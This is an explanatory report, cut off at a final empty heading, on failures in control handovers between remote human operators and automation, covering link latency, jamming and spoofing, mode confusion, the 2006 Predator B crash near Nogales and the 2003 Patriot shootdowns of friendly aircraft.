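# Handover failures between autonomous and remote human control when communications are jammed or degraded

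## How control passes between operator, radio link and machine

Remotely operated machines usually have two controllers. One is a person at a control station, who may be a few hundred metres from the machine or on another continent. The other is software, which keeps the machine stable, holds a course and, in some designs, carries out long parts of a task alone. Military drones, missile batteries, robot boats and driverless taxis all divide control this way, though the software's share varies widely.

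A handover is a transfer of control between a person and an automatic system, or between two control stations. A takeover is a handover in which the person takes control from the automatic system. Handovers can follow routine events, such as the end of a crew's shift, or disruptions, such as an enemy jamming the radio. In either case, there may be a moment when nobody is in control, or when the operator is wrong about who or what is.

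The machine needs control software largely because it is operated by radio. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a survey written at NASA's Ames research centre, Hobbs points out that an aircraft needing constant corrections from its pilot would be hard to fly over a satellite link and could not tolerate an interruption in the signal. Virtually all remotely piloted aircraft therefore carry some automation, and the pilot supervises it more than he or she flies by hand.

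### The control loop

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes remote operation as a closed loop in which the operator issues a command, the robot executes it and sends back a picture, and the operator adjusts. Every step takes time. Latency is the delay before the operator sees an event at the vehicle, plus the delay before the operator's command takes effect.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed the whole loop on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to two steering wheels, one at a desk and one in a car parked nearby. They also put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's monitor. When someone turned the desk wheel, the sensors recorded the moment each wheel began to move. The movement in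 the car switched on the lamp, and the detector recorded when the lamp's image reached the screen. Over a commercial 5G network the loop took 499 milliseconds on average, divided roughly like this:

| Command, operator to car | ms | Video, car to operator | ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel electronics | 5 | Camera | 120 |
| Processing at the desk | 10 | Processing in the car | 39 |
| Mobile network | 10 | Mobile network | 15 |
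| Processing in the car | 10 | Processing at the desk | 11 |
| Steering controller and mechanism | 270 | Monitor | 8 |
| Whole path | 306 | Whole path | 193 |

The radio network accounts for about 25 of the 499 milliseconds, and most of the rest comes from the camera and the steering. Provost and colleagues could not time those two directly, so they estimated them by subtracting the other stages from the total. The car was standing still, so the test did not measure how network delay varies when a vehicle is moving.

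A published latency figure can easily omit part of the delay. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), which describes a robot-control system with a headset display, traces a video frame through conversion, encoding, transmission, decoding and rendering, including waits in queues and buffers. The system's software clock starts only when the camera delivers a finished frame and stops before the headset shows it, so the delays at both ends need an external optical measurement. For commands, *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends timing from the operator's input to the robot's actual movement, because the control software's running time doesn't include the machine's own delay.

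Controlling an aircraft adds distance to the link. Hobbs gives about 100 milliseconds for a command to reach an aircraft from a nearby ground antenna, most of it signal processing, with a similar delay on the way back. Through a satellite, the round trip can take a second or more, though that figure dates from 2006. A remote pilot experiences both delays, while a hobbyist who watches a model plane directly experiences only the outward one. Control gets measurably harder as the delay grows. With a one-second round trip, an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second travels 70 metres before the pilot sees any response to a command.

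### Jamming, spoofing and congestion

Communications are degraded when the link still exists but is slow, patchy, one-way or losing data. The link is lost when the vehicle no longer receives commands from its operator. Hostile action, a hill, a loose cable or a crowded radio band can cause either condition.

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with interference so that the receiver cannot use it. A jammer need not be powerful if it is close. In open space, received power is proportional to P/d², where P is the transmitter's power and d is its distance from the receiver. Suppose an operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer is 1 kilometre from it. If both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger, and with a fiftieth of the operator's power it would still arrive twice as strong. Terrain, directional antennas and signal coding change these numbers, sometimes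 by a lot, but distance explains why a drone becomes harder to command as it flies away from its operator and towards an enemy. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, states as a general rule that jamming is more effective against longer links. If the operator and vehicle move close enough together, their signal can "burn through" the interference.

Whether interference blocks a radio link depends on the strength of the signals at the receiver. A two-way link has a receiver at each end, so interference can block commands at the drone or feedback at the operator's station. *Physical-Layer Reliability of Drones and Their Counter-Measures*, by Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues, includes this distinction in its model of a drone under attack. An operator whose commands are blocked can still watch the drone but cannot control it. If the video is blocked instead, the operator's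 commands still work, but nobody at the station can see their effects.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. The usual target is satellite navigation. Haider (2021), in *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components*, compares the strength of a navigation signal at the Earth's surface to a 25-watt bulb seen from 10,000 miles away. *GPS Interference*, a briefing from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that the signals also carry no authentication or encryption and that most devices accept whatever they receive. Software can detect when jamming leaves a navigation receiver without a position, but a spoofed receiver may produce a wrong position that appears valid. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) lists severe departures from the flight path and complete loss of control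 among the results of spoofing. Crews have to look for inconsistencies, and AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* mentions clock shifts, disagreements about position and false terrain warnings.

Congestion can degrade a control link without any enemy action. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that small drones' control links share spectrum with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices. On a battlefield, the competing signals may come from friendly forces. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) describes tactical radios, radars and data links all operating at once. An operator may have trouble telling these causes apart. Some of the pilots in Hobbs's account judged the link by a "snowy" camera picture, and Hobbs found no published research on how best to show pilots the present and likely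 future state of their link.

### Planned and forced handovers

The most orderly handover is from one control station to another. Haider describes how large military drones often take off under a local crew with a direct radio link, which then transfers control by satellite to a distant crew that flies the mission. Hobbs distinguishes three ways to transfer control. In a seamless transfer, control switches instantly. In a "make before you break" transfer, both stations can command the aircraft for a while, so the two pilots must avoid sending commands at the same time. In a "break before you make" transfer, the old station disconnects before the new one connects, and neither pilot can command the aircraft for several seconds or longer. The FAA stated in 2013 that it would not accept this last method for future operations in civil airspace.

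Even a planned transfer can fail if the controls at the two stations do not match. Hobbs quotes a pilot whose aircraft was parked with its engine idling and its brake on. The receiving station had the brake off and the power at 80 per cent, and when control switched over, the aircraft jumped its chocks. But the incoming crew may also notice existing errors. In another of Hobbs's reports, they saw that the aircraft's programmed response to a lost link was out of date and would have sent it through terrain.

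That programmed response is the aircraft's fallback behaviour, which may be to hold, return, land, abort or continue when the link is lost. Losing the link forces a handover from person to machine, which Hobbs divides into stages. At first the aircraft keeps following the last command it received while an onboard timer runs, because changing course at every brief dropout would be disruptive. If the timer runs out, the fallback begins. When the link returns, the pilot regains control, and any switch or lever the pilot has moved in the meantime may cause a sudden change. Hobbs warns that if the timer is set for a long period, a pilot has to treat every command as possibly the last. For example, a brief turn towards high ground is harmless only if the command to turn back gets through.

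A drone that has lost contact with its operator needs to know where it is to fly home, but an attacker may have interfered with the radio link and also jammed or spoofed the navigation signal.

Control can also pass from machine to person, when the software meets a situation outside its limits and issues a takeover request. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a drone that becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude, with a mountain in its camera view. An operator who receives only an alarm might climb to clear the mountain, taking the drone into the conditions that made it unstable. Their proposed request highlights the altitude and wind readings and includes a spoken explanation. It allows 10 seconds for the request and up to 7 more for the operator to react before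 the situation becomes critical. The request can't reach the operator if the radio link is down, even though a failing link may be the reason for the request.

### Adjustable autonomy and mode confusion

Many systems allow levels of control between fully human and fully autonomous. With adjustable autonomy, the machine's share of the decisions can change during operation, either by human choice or automatically. A drone might have modes for manual steering, following a route, circling and returning home. The advantage is that an operator can steer closely while the link is good and delegate more as it gets worse.

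Adding control modes increases the number of possible transitions between them. A system with n modes has up to n × (n − 1) transitions, so two modes allow up to 2, three allow 6 and five allow 20. Few systems permit all of them, but for each one they do permit, designers have to decide what triggers it, which settings carry over and what the operator sees, and they can get any of these wrong.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits at Ohio State University in the early 1990s, showed how trained pilots make mode errors, which are actions that would be right in one mode but are performed while the device is in another. Older devices mostly responded to user input. Newer cockpit automation could change mode on its own, either on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state, so a pilot could make an error simply by failing to notice the change.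 Sarter and Woods called the ability to track and anticipate such changes mode awareness.

One of their examples was the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. Pilots could put that aircraft into "open descent" mode in at least three ways. One was indirect and happened when the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier. In their reading, the pilot did this without expecting the mode to change. The engines went to idle, and the crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

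Sarter and Woods put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight. During an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines' thrust, and only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly. One of those four later attributed this to following standard procedure rather than understanding what the automation was doing. Sarter and Woods designed the scenario to probe for such gaps in understanding, so the percentages do not measure how often pilots err on ordinary flights. The results do show that licensed pilots can lose track of a mode even when the instruments in front of them display it.

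Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode an operator believes a system is in and its actual mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* reports related accidents and incidents in military control systems and medical equipment as well as in airliners. It attributes them to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it does, or failing to predict what follows. A radio link makes these errors harder to avoid because the mode shown on a remote operator's screen is out of date by at least the downlink delay. If the link drops and the timer runs out, the vehicle changes mode and the operator receives no notice.

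### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic argument against relying on a human operator to step in whenever the software fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including the emergencies.

Automation also erodes the skills operators need in emergencies. Someone who once controlled a plant smoothly by hand may handle it like a beginner after a long period of watching a computer do it. They may overcorrect, wait for feedback, and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. They may also not know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator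 who must take over quickly has no such period and acts on minimal information. The 17 seconds in Gundappa and colleagues' design are short by comparison, although piloting a drone around an obstacle is a much narrower task than running a plant.

Asking the operator to watch more carefully does not solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

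Bainbridge thought alarms, regular hands-on practice and good simulators could solve some of these problems. She suggested that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little real experience. For failures that unfold within seconds, she argued that the response has to be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

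*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Remote operators have an added handicap because they may lose cues such as engine noise, vibration and peripheral vision, as Sarter noted at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Transition Planning from Old to New Ground-Control Systems* (2018). Sarter also warned that moving from one vehicle per operator to several fundamentally changes the job, since the operator must switch quickly between vehicles and needs some way to grasp each one's situation at a glance.

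### Two standards for the use of force

When the machine is a weapon, the division of control is also a legal and moral question. Meaningful human control is the standard that people, not machines, should effectively determine the use of force. States and authors disagree on its definition, including what a person must know and be able to do when a weapon strikes.

A US Defense Department directive first issued in 2012 calls for autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a live link to the weapon.

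## The 2006 Predator B crash near Nogales

Before dawn on 25 April 2006, a US border-surveillance drone, a Predator B, crashed in the Arizona desert near Nogales after its pilot switched control from one console to another in the same room. Nobody had attacked the radio link, and investigators found nothing wrong with the engine. The aircraft, which has a 66-foot wingspan and can weigh up to 10,000 pounds, came down within 100 yards of a house and injured no one.

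The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. When it announced its recommendations, the NTSB (2007) said this was its first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the crash to the second from data the control station recorded.

### One lever with two functions

US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract from an army airfield at Sierra Vista. The control station had two nearly identical consoles. A General Atomics pilot normally flew from the first while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Either console could control the aircraft or the camera, so the pilot could switch to the second if the first failed.

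This flexibility meant that the same levers had different functions depending on the console's role. The one that mattered at Nogales was the condition lever:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
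| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a setting that would stop the engine as soon as the spare console took over the flying. The only protection was a checklist, which required the pilot to match the spare console's levers to the first console's before switching.

### From lock-up to crash

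A log in the station listed 16 console lock-ups since 12 December 2005, and two more delayed the accident flight on the evening of 24 April. On advice from the manufacturer's support staff, a technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51. The NTSB objected in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to Customs and Border Protection that such a swap may simply move an unsolved fault into the backup console.

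The pilots took turns flying, and the accident pilot began his second stint at 03:00. Some time later, a screen on his console went blank, and when the picture came back, the data on it had frozen. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The checklist required a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and the agency expected the avionics technician to fill in as co-pilot, but neither happened. The pilot checked that the ignition was "hot" and the stability system was on, the first two of the checklist's five numbered items, but did not complete the third, which was to match the condition lever. He later told investigators that he was in a hurry and had not used the checklist.

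| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | Condition lever registers in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | Camera video stops |
| 03:33:48 | Speed warning; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | Aircraft begins a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | Station loses all remaining data and video |
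| 03:40 | Pilot tells air traffic control that the link is lost |
| About 03:50 | Aircraft hits the ground |

The warning appeared four seconds after the switch, and data kept arriving for another two minutes. The second console was working throughout. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure.

### Why the pilot missed the engine failure

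The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. On the flying console, the upper display normally showed engine data, which turned red when something was wrong. The camera console usually did not show this data because a camera operator did not need it, and the pilot recalled that it was missing after the switch. The lower display showed the engine-out warning, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection.

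The pilot also had reason to misread the aircraft's failure to respond. One console had just frozen, which suggested that the other had too, and the technician remembered him saying that it had. The system displayed no message to confirm or rule out a lock-up. Although the pilot had been flying the same aircraft for half an hour, changing consoles left him, like Bainbridge's operators, with little information to act on.

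He also used a mobile phone to call his former instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The technician said he told the pilot to put the aircraft into its lost-link routine and then switched off the station's radio terminal. The pilot remembered making the decision himself. Nobody recorded conversations inside the station, so investigators had to rely solely on the two men's memories.

### Why the lost-link routine failed

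Deliberately cutting the link can be a sensible response to a frozen console, since the fallback can keep the aircraft flying while the crew fixes the problem. The pilot expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course. But the fuel valve was shut, so the aircraft could only glide, and switching off the terminal had left the crew with no working way to open the valve.

Radar and recorded data showed that the software began the programmed route. The aircraft then dropped below the line of sight of the station's antenna. The instructor arrived shortly after the terminal shut down and saw that the controls were in the wrong position. Neither the main station nor a mobile backup could reach the aircraft again.

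There was little time to act. The aircraft was authorised to fly at 15,000 feet, and the ground where it crashed is at about 3,800. It took roughly 17 minutes to come down, an average of about 660 feet a minute. The operating altitude had been raised from 13,000 feet earlier that month to keep the aircraft within the antenna's line of sight. At the average rate of descent, the extra 2,000 feet would have added about three minutes.

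The lost-link routine also contained an error. The pilot who prepared the mission had set its initial altitude at 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it as the aircraft moved away from the airfield. An aircraft already above its lost-link altitude skips the opening climb, so this one would have descended even with a working engine. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that a higher setting might have slowed the descent. That seems doubtful once the engine had stopped, but the mistake shows how poorly the crews understood the routine.

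When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and, to save electricity, shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that reports identity and altitude to air traffic control. The satellite link was the backup for the line-of-sight radio, although it allowed control only through the autopilot. The automatic engine restart also depended on the satellite link. Losing the engine therefore disabled both the backup link and the automatic restart, which Carrigan and colleagues argue a proper reliability analysis would have caught.

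Keeping the satellite equipment powered might still not have saved the aircraft. The engine could not restart while the lever setting held the fuel valve shut, and the software could not reopen it. Maintenance records also showed that the second console's satellite control was already out of order.

Without the transponder, controllers could not follow the descent. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA reports that its signal was lost at about 03:33, while the accident brief reports that the controller lost the code at 03:39:45. The aircraft glided out of the airspace reserved for it, and nobody on the ground knew where it was going. Customs and Border Protection had changed the lost-link route without telling the controllers, who assumed that the drone would fly home as it had before. Their supervisor expected to hear within about 45 minutes that it had landed. Neither the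 pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency.

### Training and supervision

The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, five of them in training. The Predator A console had no condition lever to match when switching consoles. There was no Predator B simulator, so he had trained on the real aircraft, and his record showed that he had not completed five training events, including the handover procedures on the ground and in the air. The NTSB found no record that anyone had specifically trained him to switch between consoles.

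The pilot had only verbal approval to fly, from a Customs and Border Protection official who was still training for the job, on the condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station. An Air Force representative who reviewed the pilot's file refused approval on 5 May, ten days after the crash, citing the missing modules.

### Pilot error or design?

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's weak oversight as contributing factors. Neither list includes the lever's design, but the board wrote to Customs and Border Protection that giving one lever two functions could cause an unintended engine shutdown if crews did not follow procedure. Its first recommendation was to modify the system so that this could not happen.

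The case against the pilot is fairly strong. The checklist was at the console, and following it would have kept the fuel on. The instructor found the error almost as soon as he looked. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew flying the Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, had also lost their engine after switching positions, but they restarted it.

But the Coast Guard incident is also the best evidence against the design. A different crew had made the same mistake 21 months earlier, and the manufacturer's consoles still allowed a pilot to transfer control with the levers mismatched. Carrigan and colleagues call the Nogales error mode confusion and argue that the station should have warned the pilot and blocked the transfer. They think more training might help, but that designers should assume operators will make mistakes. The pilot's omission was serious, and it stopped the engine because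 the lever had two functions. A simple automatic check that the lever positions matched would have made the omission harmless, so blaming the design is more useful than blaming the pilot.

The instructor's absence also fits this reading. Had he been present, he would very probably have saved the aircraft by catching a mismatch that the console could have detected by itself.

### The same error in later crashes

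The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to Customs and Border Protection. It asked for distinct warnings ranked by urgency, a transponder that keeps working when the engine stops, and a way to restart the engine without the line-of-sight link. It also asked for a readily available backup pilot and recordings of crews' conversations. A proposal already existed to block transfers between consoles whose levers were in different positions, but the agency and General Atomics had not given the board the design details it needed to judge the change.

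Military crews continued to lose aircraft to mismatched controls. Crews could reconfigure some ground stations for the MQ-9 Reaper, the Air Force version of the Predator B, to fly the older MQ-1 Predator. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a December 2012 crash in Nevada found that someone had set up the throttle wrongly while converting a station from one aircraft to the other. Before taking control, the pilot skipped the checklists that would have exposed the error. With the autopilot's altitude hold off, any throttle position except full forward commanded reverse thrust. The pilot thought he had an engine problem, turned for home and let the aircraft slow until it stalled.

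A crash in November 2015 resembled the Nogales crash even more closely. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a New York crew flying a Reaper in the Middle East region had a generator failure and arranged for a nearer station to land the aircraft. The moment the second station took control, the Reaper went into reverse thrust and stalled. It fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute while neither crew had control. The New York crew had seen the reverse-thrust indication at once, but they had already handed over the aircraft. They regained control by satellite, but the Reaper was too damaged to land, so they steered it into unpopulated ground. The receiving crew, whom investigators never interviewed, typed that their throttle calibrations "were set wrong". Air Combat Command, announcing the findings, blamed "a ground control station error",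 while the board attributed the crash to the crew's failure to calibrate the station.

These cases show that the error recurs, but not how often, because accident reports leave out handovers that went well. Carrigan and colleagues cite mishap rates for unmanned aircraft 30 to 300 times those of general aviation, but those rates include mishaps from all causes.

There is some evidence of improvement at Customs and Border Protection. Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, report that General Atomics changed its hardware and software to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. In spring 2012 they surveyed 39 of the fewer than 100 crew members who worked for the agency or its contractors. Thirty-four agreed that their aircraft had measures against such shutdowns, and 32 that it could restart its engine without a link to the ground. Only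 13 agreed that the designers had built modern human-factors engineering into the controls, while 21 disagreed. The survey recorded opinions and did not test the aircraft. Concannon also worked for General Atomics, although that connection makes the poor marks for the controls more persuasive.

The interchangeable consoles remain in use. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) describes a crew in Missouri whose Reaper lost engine power over the Mediterranean in December 2024. The crew tried a "rack swap", moving control between the two workstations. They made no mistake this time, but the swap did not help because the propeller had come loose from the engine.

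## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its crew works near the radar and launchers, rather than steering a distant machine as a remote pilot does. But the crew relies on a headquarters elsewhere to know what else is in the sky, and on software that, in one mode, fires unless someone stops it.

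### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a van that serves as the crew's control station. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a decision moves through this system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

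The radar detects an object and follows it as a "track". Software classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The crew adds any information it has from outside the system and applies the rules of engagement.

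In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, so an operator who hesitates allows the launch. In both modes, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and classification errors are more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Their apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it. Hawley mainly objects to the design because automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement.

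### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at 17,938 feet. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence.

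The board found eight contributory factors. The first was the Patriot software's classification criteria, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land matched them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the much narrower threat from Iraq.

IFF failed in both the battery and the aircraft. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying with a broken transponder, but the crew had no way of knowing they needed them. The board also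 counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a factor, although loading them would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery was also operating "autonomously", a term that here refers to its separation from headquarters, not to its software's mode. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had proper voice and data links. This degraded link left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected that the poor connection had made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. The rules of engagement still let the battery fire in self-defence, so the crew had to decide whether to fire while seeing very little of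 the airspace.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army handled human factors in the system, gives less than 10 seconds. The difference matters because the board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been hard for a crew that thought a missile was heading for them, and the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

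US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated the shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

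### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. A battery then could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. But if the software was already tracking a supposed missile, returning a launcher to ready would make the battery fire at it.

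On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on the Patriot radar. The tactical director at the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found White's aircraft.

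Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. This error, called mode confusion, was easier to make because the director was at headquarters and the mode was set at the batteries. It resembles the error at Nogales, where a lever position that was harmless on one console stopped the engine when control switched to the other.

Central Command's findings differ from this account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as finding that the centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered a battery to launch status. If the investigators are right, the order was a deliberate step towards firing, based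 on a wrong identification. Hawley's 2007 study also described the jet as misclassified and did not mention a false track, which leaves some doubt about his later version.

In both accounts, the battery was in contact with its headquarters but still shot down the aircraft. Two batteries reported the same missile, which must have made the mistake more convincing. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

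A third incident involved an American F-16. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a Patriot crew had left their system running automatically while they took cover, and the system targeted the jet as an enemy. The pilot fired on the battery, believing it was Iraqi.

### Separating the causes

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classification | Broad criteria fitted a descending aircraft whose IFF was silent | False missile track, or a jet mistaken for a missile |
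| Lost contact with headquarters | Radio relay only, without the wider air picture | Contact worked, and headquarters shared the mistake |
| Trust in automation | Crew accepted the missile symbol and fired | Batteries stayed in automatic mode, and staff accepted the track |
| Thin training | Practice on generic threats rather than false alarms | In Hawley's account, the director did not foresee the effect of "ready" |

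Of these causes, only faulty classification was necessary for both shootdowns. The board was sure that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado engagement, but less sure about the effect of better communications. The case for blaming the missing equipment is therefore good but not conclusive.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Department, found that the links needed to share and match tracks between Patriot, warships and radar aircraft were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own battalion was sometimes weak. The task force also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

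The task force's figures help to explain why crews trusted a system that could make such errors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones. The two shootdowns amounted to about 0.005 per cent of sorties but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a recommendation to fire even after seeing thousands of correct classifications.

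Training did little to prepare crews for this. Hawley reports that earlier operational tests had revealed misclassifications, but that the information never reached training or operating procedures. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews trusted the automation partly because of how they were trained, so it seems unfair to blame individual operators for that trust.

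Some of the blame lies in how the Pentagon buys weapons. *Patriot Wars* describes a one-way process in which most serious evaluation comes just before formal milestones, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases supporting a theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

### Hawley's argument against relying on supervision

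Under supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes when necessary. Hawley argues that people are very poor at this, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably with a complex system.

Part of the problem is that operators who mostly watch must take over at short notice, as Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Researchers have also measured in the laboratory how long such operators take to catch up. Long periods of correct operation make the problem worse because operators become less inclined to check the system.

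The software is also "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The operator has to handle these, and needs a deep understanding of the system to notice that something is wrong. Operators rarely get this understanding from training, partly because extreme situations are hard to simulate. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. In his experience, the US requirement for "positive human control" over such systems has often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

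The difference between Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes matters less if an operator approves every recommendation within seconds. The Ministry of Defence's summary describes the Patriot crew launching the missile at the Tornado but does not name the mode, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic operation. Even in semi-automatic mode, the same crew, with the same training and information, might well have fired.

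Hawley had made much of this argument in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", though he adds that specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur but not their number or timing. His argument also explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. Even a fully alert crew in the Tornado case would have seen the same missile symbol and received no IFF reply, and without a proper link to headquarters they had little basis for objecting.

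He is not entirely consistent about the remedy. He calls for crews with much greater expertise but admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

### Why the automation exists

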